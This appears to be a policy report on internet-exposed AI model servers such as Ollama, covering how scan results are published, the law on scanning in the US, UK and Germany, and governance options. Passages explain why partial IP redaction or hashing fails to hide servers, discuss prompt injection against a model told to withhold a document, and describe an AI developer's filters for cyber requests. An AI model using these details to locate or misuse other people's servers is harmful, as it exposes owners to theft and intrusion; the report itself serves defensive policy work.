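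Researchers who scan for exposed servers also have to decide how much of their data to publish. The safest choice is to publish only the total number of exposed servers. A software maker can learn from the total that its default settings leave servers exposed, without intruders learning where any server is.

An inaccurate total can still do harm. Cyera's unsupported figure of 300,000 was a count of exposed servers, but The Hacker News reported that the flaw "likely impacts" more than 300,000. Even if the figure was right, some of those servers would already have had the February update. A count is more useful when its publisher gives the date and method and reports unpatched servers separately from the total exposed.

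It is harder to decide whether to publish a scan's search terms, because they let others check the count but also find the servers. Hou and colleagues published theirs for several programs. For Ollama, this probably saved attackers only a few minutes, since its default port and greeting are well known. Search terms could help attackers more with an unusual program that nobody has yet learned to recognise. In that case, researchers could publish the totals first and give the search terms to other researchers on request.

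Sample entries can make a report more convincing, but removing a server's name is often not enough to hide it. Each of the four numbers in an IPv4 address runs from 0 to 255, so if a researcher blacks out only the last one, a scanner can check all 256 possible addresses in about a second. Replacing each address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, isn't much better, because a graphics processor can compute a simple hash of every public IPv4 address within seconds and look for a match. A random label that isn't derived from the address avoids this problem.

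The rest of the sample can also identify the server. A custom model name may contain the company's name, and an intruder may be able to find the server by searching a device search engine for an unusual phrase from the sample. Researchers can usually make the same point with an invented example or a general description, such as "a model trained on legal documents".

A full list of addresses is the most dangerous form of release. Owners could get the same information in a private message, and the list saves intruders the work of scanning. Hou and colleagues write that public platforms which collect openly accessible Ollama servers make the problem worse. This is very likely true, because such lists also attract people who would never scan themselves, as with the decoy that ended up in an offering of "free" models.

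Taking down a list would mainly stop these casual users. A determined attacker can rebuild one from Shodan in minutes, and old copies may remain online. But casual users can still cost an owner money, and the platform has little legitimate purpose that would justify this. If its operators want to help people who can't afford a model, they could list only servers whose owners have agreed to share them.

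Researchers sometimes need full lists of exposed servers to check each other's work or to study how exposure changes. They can share a list privately with people who agree not to publish it, or publish it once most of the servers can no longer be reached at the listed addresses. Publishing later is still risky because some exposed Ollama servers stay at the same address for months, so a researcher would first have to check the list again and remove every server that still responds.

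Owners need the data sooner than other researchers do. A researcher with a new list of exposed servers can send each network operator only the addresses on its own network, directly or through Shadowserver.

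## Is it legal to scan AI services or to publish a tool that does?

Searching a public index for AI servers is legal in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Merely connecting to one is very unlikely to be an offence, but attacking one without permission usually is. Reading an open server's model list or sending it a prompt is a harder case, because neither requires getting past any protection, and the three countries treat this differently. Publishing a scanner is generally lawful if its author doesn't intend it for crime, though the British offence is broad enough to leave some doubt.

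### Three definitions of unauthorised access

All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Article 2 requires them to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right", but lets each country limit the offence to people who get past a security measure. The three countries' laws differ on this point:

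- **United States.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and so obtain information. It doesn't define authorisation.
- **United Kingdom.** Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers anyone who makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access nor has consent from someone who does. Nobody has to break a password.
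- **Germany.** Section 202a of the Criminal Code covers people who gain access to data by overcoming its protection. The data must be "specially secured" against unauthorised access, according to the wording in *Synopse* (2024), a comparison of the code with a proposed reform.

### What American courts have decided

In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the CFAA conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter a part of a computer that is off limits to them, not when they use a permitted part for a bad reason. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) calls this a "gates-up-or-down" approach. The digital rights group EFF points out that the earlier reading had let companies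 make their terms of use criminally enforceable.

For open servers, the important question is what counts as a gate. An analysis in Lawfare points to a footnote suggesting that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password. On that reading, an open Ollama server has no closed gate, so a stranger's prompt isn't unauthorised. But in another footnote, the Court left open whether limits in contracts or policies also count.

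The decision most helpful to researchers is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California found that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied, because anyone could view the profiles without a password. The ruling was preliminary and binds only courts in the western states. The court also said that website owners could still sue on other grounds. hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

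Andrew Auernheimer was prosecuted over information that nobody had meant to publish. In 2010 his associate found that an AT&T web address revealed an iPad owner's email address to anyone who added the right serial number. A script tried many numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer, and he was sentenced to 41 months. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court said the trial had produced no evidence that anyone got past a password or similar barrier, but it didn't decide whether the access was a crime.

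An open Ollama server resembles AT&T's page more than a LinkedIn profile, because LinkedIn's users wanted strangers to see their profiles. A court could therefore limit *hiQ* to information that someone chose to publish. The best argument against that limit is that someone who requests a page or a model list can see only that the server answered, not what its owner intended. A rule based on the owner's intentions would make it hard to know when an ordinary request is a crime. That argument is weaker for a researcher who already believes the server is open by mistake.

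The CFAA also has a fraud offence, which excludes cases where the only thing taken is computer use worth $5,000 or less in a year. It therefore can't apply to a single test prompt, but it could apply to someone who resells access. The Act separately punishes people who intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, so someone who deletes an owner's models could be committing a crime even if a court decided that anyone was allowed to connect.

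### What American prosecutors promise

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to improve security. Demanding money to keep quiet about a flaw would not qualify, but a study that sends one arithmetic problem to a random sample of open servers and warns their owners probably would.

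The policy doesn't make the research legal. The department can change it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws, or prevent companies from suing. Researchers can use *hiQ* to argue their case in court, but the policy gives them only an official's promise not to bring a particular kind of case.

### Why a missing password matters less in Britain

A British case from 2005 shows how little intrusion section 1 requires. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal and then began to suspect that its website was fraudulent. He altered the web address to see whether the site would reveal files outside its public area. It didn't, and he did no damage, but a magistrates' court convicted and fined him £400.

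Consent can be implied. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court accepted that someone with an email address ordinarily consents to receiving messages, but not to a flood of messages meant to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a public website's owner consents to ordinary visits. But a developer who opens an Ollama server to three colleagues consents to access by those three, and it is hard to argue that this consent extends to everyone else.

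The prosecution also has to prove that the visitor knew the access was unauthorised. Recklessness is not enough, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. A visitor who honestly thought a server was a free public service would have a defence. Researchers would find that defence harder to argue if their paper described the servers as misconfigured, since that suggests they knew the owners hadn't meant to give the public access.

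### Why it matters more in Germany

Section 202a generally doesn't cover data on an open server, because there is no protection to overcome. A stranger who reads the model list or sends an ordinary prompt probably doesn't commit this offence, even if the owner would object.

However, bypassing even weak protection can be a crime. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a company's software and used it to enter a database containing other customers' data. A regional court upheld the conviction. A researcher who tries a well-known default key on a LiteLLM gateway therefore takes a much greater legal risk than one who contacts a gateway without a key.

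Under Section 303a, it is a separate offence to unlawfully delete or alter someone else's data, rather than just read it, even if the data isn't protected. Deleting a model from an open Ollama server could fall under this section.

### The five depths of contact

The table applies these laws to an open server whose owner hasn't agreed to the contact.

| Depth of contact | United States | England and Wales | Germany |
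|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an index | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Connecting | Almost certainly lawful | Very probably lawful | Almost certainly lawful |
| Reading a model list | Probably lawful | Unsettled | Probably lawful |
| Sending a prompt | Unsettled | Probably an offence if the sender knows the owner hasn't agreed | Probably lawful if it changes nothing |
| Testing an attack | Often unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if it overcomes protection or alters data; otherwise unsettled |

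Someone who searches a search company's index uses only that company's computers, with its permission. The company did the scanning, so any legal questions about the scan mainly concern the company. This doesn't hold if the user asks the company to run a new scan of a chosen address.

Merely connecting to a server rarely harms anyone. A federal court in Georgia held in 2000, in *Moulton v. VC3*, that a port scan caused no "damage" under the CFAA because it hadn't impaired the network. The purpose of a scan can change the result, though. Finland's Supreme Court decided in 2003 that a teenager who scanned a bank's ports had attempted a break-in. Scanning one bank for a way in is easier to treat as an attempted crime than contacting every address once for a survey.

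Whether English law allows a scanner to request the model list is harder to say, because the server has to run a program and send data to produce it. A court might decide that an operator whose service offers the list to every caller has implicitly consented to callers reading it. No reported British case appears to have tested this for a model server.

Sending a prompt goes further because it uses the owner's hardware or credit and may delay the owner's requests. Section 3 of the British Act covers unauthorised acts by people who are reckless about hindering access to a program, even temporarily. Asking a model to do one small sum is unlikely to cause trouble, but a study that makes a server load four large models in succession could.

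Attack tests are the riskiest form of contact, even when the tester takes nothing. Padilla's tests of other people's MCP servers would be difficult to defend under the British Act. In Germany, prompt injection raises the new question of whether an instruction to a model counts as special protection. A court would have to decide this if an operator instructed a model not to reveal a document and a stranger used prompt injection to obtain it. The court could reasonably answer no, since models don't reliably follow such instructions. A separate filter that checks each answer would look more like special protection.

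### Offences for making or sharing tools

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires countries to criminalise programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the person who makes or shares them intends that use. It excludes tools made for other purposes, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system." This exception doesn't cover every use of a tool, so someone may lawfully publish a scanner and then break the law by running its attack tests on a stranger's server.

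The British offence goes further than the treaty, because section 3A makes it a crime to supply an "article" while believing that it is likely to be used for a computer offence, even if the supplier doesn't want that. The maximum sentence is two years. An article includes data in electronic form, so the section could cover a list of open servers as well as a program.

The Act doesn't specify whether "likely" means that at least one person will misuse a tool or that a typical copy will be misused. The difference matters for popular tools. If 10,000 people download a scanner and one in a thousand misuses it, at least one person will almost certainly use it illegally, even though a typical copy won't be misused. Under the first reading, the offence could cover nearly every widely used security tool. Under the second, it is much narrower.

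The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the author made the tool solely for crime, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and whether the author gave it to a vetted group or posted it openly. Suspicion that someone might misuse the tool is not enough. These factors would favour Julius because it only identifies services. AIMap has an obvious defensive purpose, but it is openly available and includes attacks.

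How a tool's makers present it can also be evidence of what they believed. AIMap's legal disclaimer helps its makers here, but Bishop Fox's *AIMap Demo*, an announcement for an online event, says AIMap's creator will test "publicly exposed AI systems in real time" without saying whose they are. If the owners had agreed, the announcement would have set a better example by saying so.

Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, often called the hacker paragraph, makes it a crime to prepare an access offence by making or sharing passwords, or programs whose purpose is to commit one. The penalty is up to two years in prison. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program is covered only if its author designed it for crime, not just because criminals can use it. Ordinary dual-use scanners are therefore lawful. The case against a tool that only finds servers without passwords is weaker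 still, because entering such servers doesn't generally violate section 202a, the access offence.

The CFAA has no general offence of making hacking tools, so publishing a general scanner is lawful in most circumstances. But the Act punishes people who traffic in passwords with intent to defraud, and American law also punishes anyone who intentionally helps someone else commit a crime. Selling working keys to other people's gateways is therefore illegal.

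A United Nations cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains a similar rule on tools in Article 11, with the same exception for authorised testing. The UN crime office, UNODC, says the treaty takes effect only after 40 states become parties and is open for signature until 31 December 2026. India and Norway signed in September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The treaty also encourages states to recognise the work of security researchers, but it leaves the conditions to national law and so does not itself give researchers a legal defence.

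### Britain's promised defence

The British government promised on 9 December 2026 to add a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) says this will let security companies test organisations' defences "without fear of prosecution". Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or under what safeguards. According to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the government intends to make the change through its National Security Bill but had not yet published the bill. Researchers can't rely on the defence until Parliament passes it.

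The defence proposed in the UK's cybercrime law reform may be very narrow. In May, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cited sources who had seen the proposals and said the defence would cover only scans of internet-facing systems. A researcher would have to be a British national with a professional accreditation held by about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry. They would also have to do the work personally, which leaves it unclear whether an AI agent could run the scan for them.

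Under those proposals, researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. For an open Ollama server, that could mean stopping once the server returned its model list without requiring a password. In that case, Censys could not have measured how few open servers answer a prompt. The government worries that criminals would use a broader defence as cover. It could address much of this concern by protecting specified low-impact tests, such as sending one harmless prompt, without allowing researchers to exploit what they find.

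Until then, British researchers depend on prosecutors' judgment. Under the official guidance, prosecutors consider damage, financial gain and attempts to hide, all of which favour careful research, but the guidance has no specific promise like the American one. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* calls the British guidance considerably more vague. The campaign has a reason to stress the contrast because it wants the law changed, but the British guidance is less specific.

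### Germany's stalled reform and Portugal's new law

Germany drafted a stronger protection in 2024. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* argued that criminal law should not deter work that benefits society. Its new paragraph in section 202a would have permitted access necessary to find a security flaw, as long as the researcher intended to report the flaw to someone responsible for the system, to the software's maker or to the BSI. The draft did not change section 202c, but heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* explains that the drafters expected the protection to extend to it, because preparing for lawful access isn't preparing for a crime.

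The governing coalition collapsed that November, before the draft became law. The digital industry association Bitkom was still asking the new government to revive the reform in June 2026, when it last updated its lobbying register entry, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025). In August the country's computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), complained that German law prevents outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly, even though EU rules now require companies to report them.

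British companies told The Record that Germany's rules are less restrictive than Britain's. Both complaints can be right, because German law is more lenient about servers that have no password but gives well-meaning researchers no special protection once they get past a password.

Portugal has gone further by exempting some security research from punishment. The exemption is in Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. To qualify, researchers must not seek an economic advantage or violate protected personal data, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports. They must also do no more than is needed to find the flaw, and must report it promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre.

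These conditions suit someone who finds one flaw in one company's system, but they are awkward for a survey of 10,000 open servers, because the researcher can't identify most of the owners. A workable rule for surveys would let researchers meet the reporting duty by sending the servers' addresses to network operators or to a national response team.

### A researcher in Munich and a server in Manchester

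Suppose a German researcher in Munich uses Shodan to find an open Ollama server in Manchester. She reads its model list, asks one model to add two numbers, and publishes her scanner on GitHub.

Her Shodan search is clearly lawful. The other two contacts are probably lawful in Germany, because she didn't bypass any protection. British law also applies to them, since section 1 covers access from abroad to a computer in England. Under British law, it is unsettled whether reading the list was an offence, and sending the sum probably was one if she knew that the owner hadn't agreed. If she had deleted a model to prove that she could, she would probably have broken the law in both countries.

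A researcher can lawfully publish the scanner in Germany if she made it for research. The British offence of supplying tools for computer misuse probably doesn't apply to her. For someone acting abroad, the Computer Misuse Act lists a sufficient link to Britain for this offence only if the person is a UK national and the act is also a crime where they did it. A prosecutor might argue instead that she supplied the tool in England whenever someone there downloaded it, but that argument is untested.

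In practice she runs little risk. Germany's constitution prevents her extradition to Britain, and British prosecutors would have little reason to prosecute her for asking a model to do a harmless sum. They could still charge her if she later travelled to Manchester. The proposed British defence would not protect her, because she isn't British and sent a prompt after finding the problem.

The British Act would still apply to a researcher in Manchester who sent a prompt to a server in Munich, because she would be in England when she sent it. Researchers have to consider the law where they are and the law where each server is. For a survey of the whole internet, that could mean the laws of more than a hundred countries.

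### Personal data

A scan that breaks no computer crime law may still break data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and the UK has kept a similar law. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's highest court ruled that even a changing IP address can be personal data if the person holding it has a legal way to identify the user. A list of Ollama servers on home connections could therefore contain personal data, even if the researcher copied it from Shodan.

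The GDPR doesn't prohibit such research. A university or company can often rely on its legitimate interest in security, if this outweighs the effect on the people whose data it collects. It must collect no more data than it needs, which is a legal duty as well as an ethical one. It must also keep the data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. Finally, it must inform the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, in which case it should publish the information instead.

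The questions researchers ask a model can greatly affect whether they collect personal data. The answer to an arithmetic question is unlikely to contain any, but a server's standing instructions may include employees' names, and a model connected to company files could reveal medical records. The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify collecting it.

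In Britain, obtaining personal data from an exposed AI server could also be a crime. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to obtain personal data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that controls it, though there are defences, including public interest. The offence doesn't require getting past a password. A stranger who asks an open server to summarise its personnel files could commit the offence even if a court found that anyone was free to connect.

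Honeypot operators have similar duties towards their visitors. The decoy that ended up in an offering of "free" models received file contents from a coding agent. An operator in the EU who keeps such a session may hold personal data about the agent's user and anyone named in the files, and needs to remove that data before sharing the logs.

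## Which governance options would reduce misuse without stopping defensive scanning?

Requiring a login by default in programs such as Ollama would probably prevent more misuse than any restriction on scanners, and it would interfere little with defensive scanning. A scanner could still find the server, but a stranger couldn't use it. Hosting companies could protect some of the owners who never update their software. Computer crime law can punish someone who misuses a server, but it leaves the server exposed. Restrictions on search engines and scanners would mainly hinder beginners, and export controls hardly apply to scanners.

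| Option | What it makes harder for attackers | Cost to defenders | How people get around it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login by default | Using a server | Small, mostly setup work | Owners turn it off or keep old versions | Good for the share of servers that are open, weak for the total |
| Blocking or alerts by hosting companies | Reaching a server | Small if customers can lift the block | Another port or host | Moderate, from other services |
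| Checks, delays or redaction at search engines | Finding and identifying servers | Moderate, unless owners can see their own entries at once | Scanning directly or using another search engine | Weak |
| Export controls | Almost nothing, because most scanners fall outside them | High if governments extend them to scanners | Publishing the tool or running it remotely | Weak |
| Pall Mall Process | Almost nothing at present | Low at present | Not signing, or signing and changing nothing | Little sign of effect |
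| Separate release of attack tests | Attacking harder targets, such as MCP servers | Small | Writing the missing tests | None that is direct |
| AI developers' access controls | Writing and running new attacks | Moderate: refusals and paperwork | Open-weight models, stolen access | Mostly the developers' own tests |

### A login by default

The chat interface Open WebUI requires a login by default, and only 0.2% of the exposed copies that Marr found were open. Exposed copies of Ollama, which has no login, are far more likely to be open. Many people run both programs, so greater care among Open WebUI's owners probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

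Ollama could generate a random key when it first starts, let programs on the same machine read it, and require it from everyone else. Each installation needs a different key because intruders try well-known example keys, as one did on Zenity Labs' decoys.

The database program Redis introduced a similar protection in 2016. If an owner hasn't set a password or chosen which network addresses Redis listens on, it refuses connections from other machines and returns an error that explains how to connect safely. The developer with three colleagues would see such an error just as they were about to open the server to everyone. However, the official Redis container turns this protection off so that other containers can connect. Ollama would need a login that still works in its container, because its public default causes the most trouble there.

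The figures for databases are less encouraging than those for Open WebUI. The number of Redis servers that required no authentication did not fall between 2015, when the scanning company BinaryEdge found about 35,000, and 2022, when Censys found 39,405. By then, they made up only 11% of the 350,675 Redis servers exposed to the internet.

MongoDB, another database, changed its official Linux packages in 2014 to listen only on the local machine, and extended this to all its versions in 2017. Shodan's founder, John Matherly, counted about 30,000 MongoDB databases without a login in July 2015 and 35,000 that December. In July 2020 an attacker left ransom notes in 22,900 databases, about 47% of those then reachable, implying a total of about 49,000. Neither database is a clear example of a safer default reducing the total. But these counts used different methods, and the new defaults may have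 prevented a much larger rise, because both programs had probably gained many users.

One reason to expect slow progress is that some owners would keep running old versions. If owners adopted a version with a login as slowly as they installed the fix for Ollama's 2024 flaw, about 640 of the 7,675 open servers in Rapid7's November count would still lack a login nearly two years later. Servers whose owners turned the login off would add to that number.

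A warning when a server becomes public would help less, partly because the program's own settings don't show whether it can be reached from the internet. The program could check for requests from public addresses, but requests through a tunnel or proxy can appear to come from the local machine. It could instead ask an outside service to connect back, as Anyscale's tool for Ray does, but the service's operator would then learn where the exposed servers are. Owners may also ignore the warning. OpenClaw warns against accepting connections from other machines, and Zenity Labs has seen owners do it anyway.

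Requiring a login would barely affect defensive scanning, since scanners can often identify the software from the server's refusal. It would mainly inconvenience people whose existing programs call Ollama without a key, who would have to change a setting once.

### What the EU will require of software makers

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, will legally require many makers to provide safer defaults. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The annex to the *Cyber Resilience Act* requires products to have "a secure by default configuration", unless the maker and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act also requires suitable protection, such as a login, against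 unauthorised access.

The Act doesn't list the settings that count as secure, but a maker would struggle to argue that a container is secure if its standard start command lets anyone on the internet delete its models. A maker that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Makers must also publish information about a flaw once a security update that fixes it is available. This duty would have helped with the flaw that Ollama fixed without telling its users. The reporting duty that began in September would not have been enough, because it covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and CISA listed no known exploitation of this one.

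Whether the Act covers an open-source program depends largely on how its maker earns money. The Act generally exempts free software that its maker doesn't monetise. The compliance vendor Sorena says outside funding doesn't automatically make a project commercial, but donations can if they work like a price, such as when only donors get updates. The Act's introduction also treats software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform for selling other services. Ollama is free, but the company behind it sells access to larger cloud models through the same program, so the Act's full duties plausibly apply.

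The Act may regulate the program vLLM more lightly because vLLM belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, which the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner counts among the "stewards" that have lighter duties. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development, but it doesn't have to ship secure defaults and can't be fined. A company that sells a product containing vLLM has the full duties for that product, but those duties don't protect someone who downloads vLLM directly.

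The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on these questions isn't binding, and as Thomas Murray (2026) notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act also generally exempts products that were on the market before December 2027, unless their makers substantially modify them later. It could still affect products sold outside Europe, because makers would have little reason to maintain a less secure version for other markets.

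### Blocking and alerts by hosting companies

A few hosting companies could reach many owners at once. Hou and colleagues traced 88,257 of the exposed AI services they found to Amazon, more than a quarter of the total, and over 100,000 to many smaller hosts. They argue that the big platforms can enforce rules efficiently, but that practices vary too much among the small ones for this to work there. The big companies' share of real servers is probably lower, because Amazon hosts many suspected decoys and some of the other large companies only relay traffic.

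Cloud providers could block incoming connections to Ollama's default port until the customer asks for them. Amazon has long done something similar with outgoing email, because spammers rent cloud machines. A customer who wants a public Ollama server could lift the block in a minute, but a developer who changed a setting to give three colleagues access would have to make a second, more obvious decision before strangers could connect.

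The benefit of blocking Ollama's default port would vary by hosting company. Amazon's cloud already blocks incoming connections to a new machine until the customer allows them, so the owner of an open server there has usually overridden that safeguard. Many cheaper hosts have no firewall by default, so a block would help more there. It would miss the roughly one in five Ollama servers on other ports, and some owners would switch ports to avoid it.

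Telnet, an old remote login service, is the best precedent that has data. In 2016 the Mirai botnet used it to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, and some internet providers blocked Telnet's port in response. Rapid7's scans found about 15 million exposed Telnet services in 2016 and about 10 million a year later. Blocking doesn't explain the whole drop, because owners were also replacing or fixing devices, but exposure fell by about a third in one year, much faster than it did under the new database defaults.

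Home internet providers could do the same for Ollama, since few households need to accept Ollama requests from strangers. EU net neutrality rules allow such blocking only while it is necessary for security, so a provider would need evidence of a continuing problem.

A hosting company can also scan its own addresses and alert any customer whose server accepts requests without a key. Unlike an outside researcher, it knows whom to contact. The scan doesn't need to send a prompt, because a publicly readable model list is enough to justify a warning. However, hosts that don't monitor abuse now are unlikely to start because of Ollama.

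Hosting companies should be more careful about blocking outbound scans. If they closed the account of every customer who scans the internet, researchers and warning services would lose their machines first. Criminals could move to hosts that ignore complaints, as the marketplace that Pillar studied apparently had.

### Access rules at device search engines

Device search engines already limit what people can see, but mostly by price. Shodan lets anyone with an email address open an account, but it shows free users only a small number of results and reserves its filter for known vulnerabilities for academic and more expensive plans. Basic paid membership has long cost about $49. Censys gives wider access to some researchers who apply and describe their project. These rules discourage casual browsing, but a thief who expects to resell thousands of dollars' worth of model access can easily afford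 $49.

An identity check would deter people who don't want their name linked to a search, and it would help police trace those who misuse the results. But all the major search engines would have to adopt it. If only Shodan and Censys did, attackers could use FOFA or ZoomEye, which are Chinese, or buy someone else's account.

The effect of a delay depends on how long servers stay reachable. In SentinelLABS's data, hosts seen more than 100 times made up about three quarters of those observed on an average day. Most of these would still be reachable after a 30-day delay, so attackers would lose few usable targets. A list of MCP servers like Padilla's goes out of date much faster, so even a short delay could make much of it outdated.

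Search engines could also hide the addresses of open model servers and show only totals. That would preserve much of the value for research, but owners looking for their own forgotten servers would learn that they exist but not where they are. To fix this, the search engine could show full, immediate results for a network to anyone who proves they control it. Researchers who want to warn other people about their exposed servers would still need broader access.

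Identity checks create a privacy risk, because a record of who searched for what could expose a journalist investigating a government's surveillance equipment. Letting an organization search its own network after proving it controls that network avoids part of this problem, since the search engine doesn't need to know which employee is searching. A researcher who wants data on everyone's networks would still have to give a name, but the search engine could delete its search logs after a few weeks.

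Even perfect rules would delay a skilled attacker looking for Ollama servers by only about half a day, though they would matter more for services that are hard to find by scanning. No experiment has yet shown that hiding servers reduces the total number of attacks.

### Whether export controls cover scanners

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or software abroad. Forty-two countries agree on common lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which added some hacking tools in 2013. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) gives the lists' definition of "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to extract or change data, or in some cases take control. The controls apply to the systems that create, deliver or command such software.

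An ordinary scanner does none of this. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, confirms in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) that the rule does not cover port scanners, or vulnerability scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them and extracting data. This exempts Julius and the parts of AIMap that find and identify servers.

AIMap's attack tests come closer to meeting the definition, but they are free to download, and the American rules don't cover publicly available software. A commercial scanner with unpublished attack tests would be harder to classify. Reading the system prompt of an open server doesn't bypass any protection, but a test designed to get past a filter and copy data from behind it might meet the definition.

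A foreign customer might not need to receive the software. According to BIS, a tester who runs a tool from a server in the United States isn't exporting it, even if the client is abroad. Bromley and Brockmann found that countries disagree about whether remote use of controlled software counts as an export. Enforcement also seems weak in places. A separate EU rule lets governments control surveillance tools that aren't on the control lists, but there are no reports of any member state applying it to an exporter.

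Security researchers objected strongly when the United States first proposed adopting the intrusion software controls in 2015. The Export Compliance Training Institute describes a "deluge" of comments, many warning that the wording was too broad and would discourage legitimate research on security flaws. Researchers often have to send attack code across borders to prove that a flaw exists, and they can't wait weeks for a licence while attackers exploit the flaw.

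The Wassenaar countries addressed most of this objection in 2017 by exempting technical information that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and BIS later wrote these changes into the American rule. But the exemption covers sharing with people responsible for fixing the problem, so two researchers in different countries who want to compare unpublished techniques may still need legal advice.

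Just Security reports that privacy advocates argued for the controls to keep intrusion and surveillance tools away from repressive governments. It would be a mistake to drop the controls just because they are awkward for researchers. But people involved in the negotiations said they were targeting large commercial surveillance systems, not the tools researchers commonly use, so governments can pursue the privacy goal without restricting scanners. A repressive government also gains far less from a list of open Ollama servers than from software that reads a dissident's phone.

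### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. Its main product so far is the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a voluntary code that 27 countries support. The code doesn't define the tools it covers. Bromley and Brockmann report that officials are focusing on spyware, hacking for hire, and the trade in vulnerabilities and exploits, so the code appears not to cover scanners.

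The marketplace that resells access to AI models fits better. The Process's early working definitions mention businesses that provide a way into other people's computers, which their customers then use without permission. But a criminal marketplace won't follow a voluntary code, and its core business is probably illegal already.

Supporters of tighter limits think the Pall Mall Process is too weak even for spyware. In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs says that without a way to hold governments to account, the code is "a mere declaration of intent". The evidence so far supports her, as a study described in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little sign that any signatory had changed its behaviour.

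A Lawfare article proposes adding an accountability mechanism and extending the Process to non-commercial tools and tools that governments develop. Accountability would be useful whichever tools the code covers. Extending the code to non-commercial tools is riskier, because a broad definition could include a free scanner with attack tests, such as AIMap. Companies would then face restrictions on a tool they use on their own networks, while attackers kept their copies. The same article raises doubts about how far governments can shape this market without pushing it underground. If governments extend the code, they should exclude tools that only find and identify services.

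An industry code was due in November 2026. Panagiotopoulos reports that responses to the consultation stressed vetting customers. Vetting is realistic for a spyware company with a few dozen clients, but the maker of a free scanner usually doesn't know who its users are.

### Separating attack tests from scanners

No binding standard governs how security companies release scanners. Under a reasonable voluntary standard, companies would publish attack tests as a separate package, and their scanners would identify themselves in requests and contact only addresses the user has entered. Security conferences and employers could insist on these conditions before they promote a tool. Code-hosting sites are less likely to do so, because they mainly act against projects that people are using in ongoing attacks.

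With separate packages, a professional tester would need a few minutes to install the second one. A company that only wants to find its forgotten servers would not need it. For a beginner who wants to attack MCP servers, the missing package could be a real obstacle.

An attacker can delete the identifying text or recombine the packages. Identification would still help with careless users, and it would let honeypot operators measure how often people misuse a particular tool, which nobody can do reliably now.

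The value of keeping tests out of AIMap increasingly depends on whether an AI model will write them. If any chatbot would do so on request, leaving them out would delay a beginner by an afternoon at most.

### AI developers' limits on cyber work

The largest AI developers now block many requests for help with attacks and give some verified professionals wider access. Anthropic sorted requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

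- **Prohibited use**, such as making ransomware. The model's filters aimed to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. The filters were expected to block this too until Anthropic could better identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, including scanning publicly accessible systems and listing their services. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction as a safety margin.
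- **Benign use**, such as configuring a firewall or applying updates. The filters were not meant to block it.

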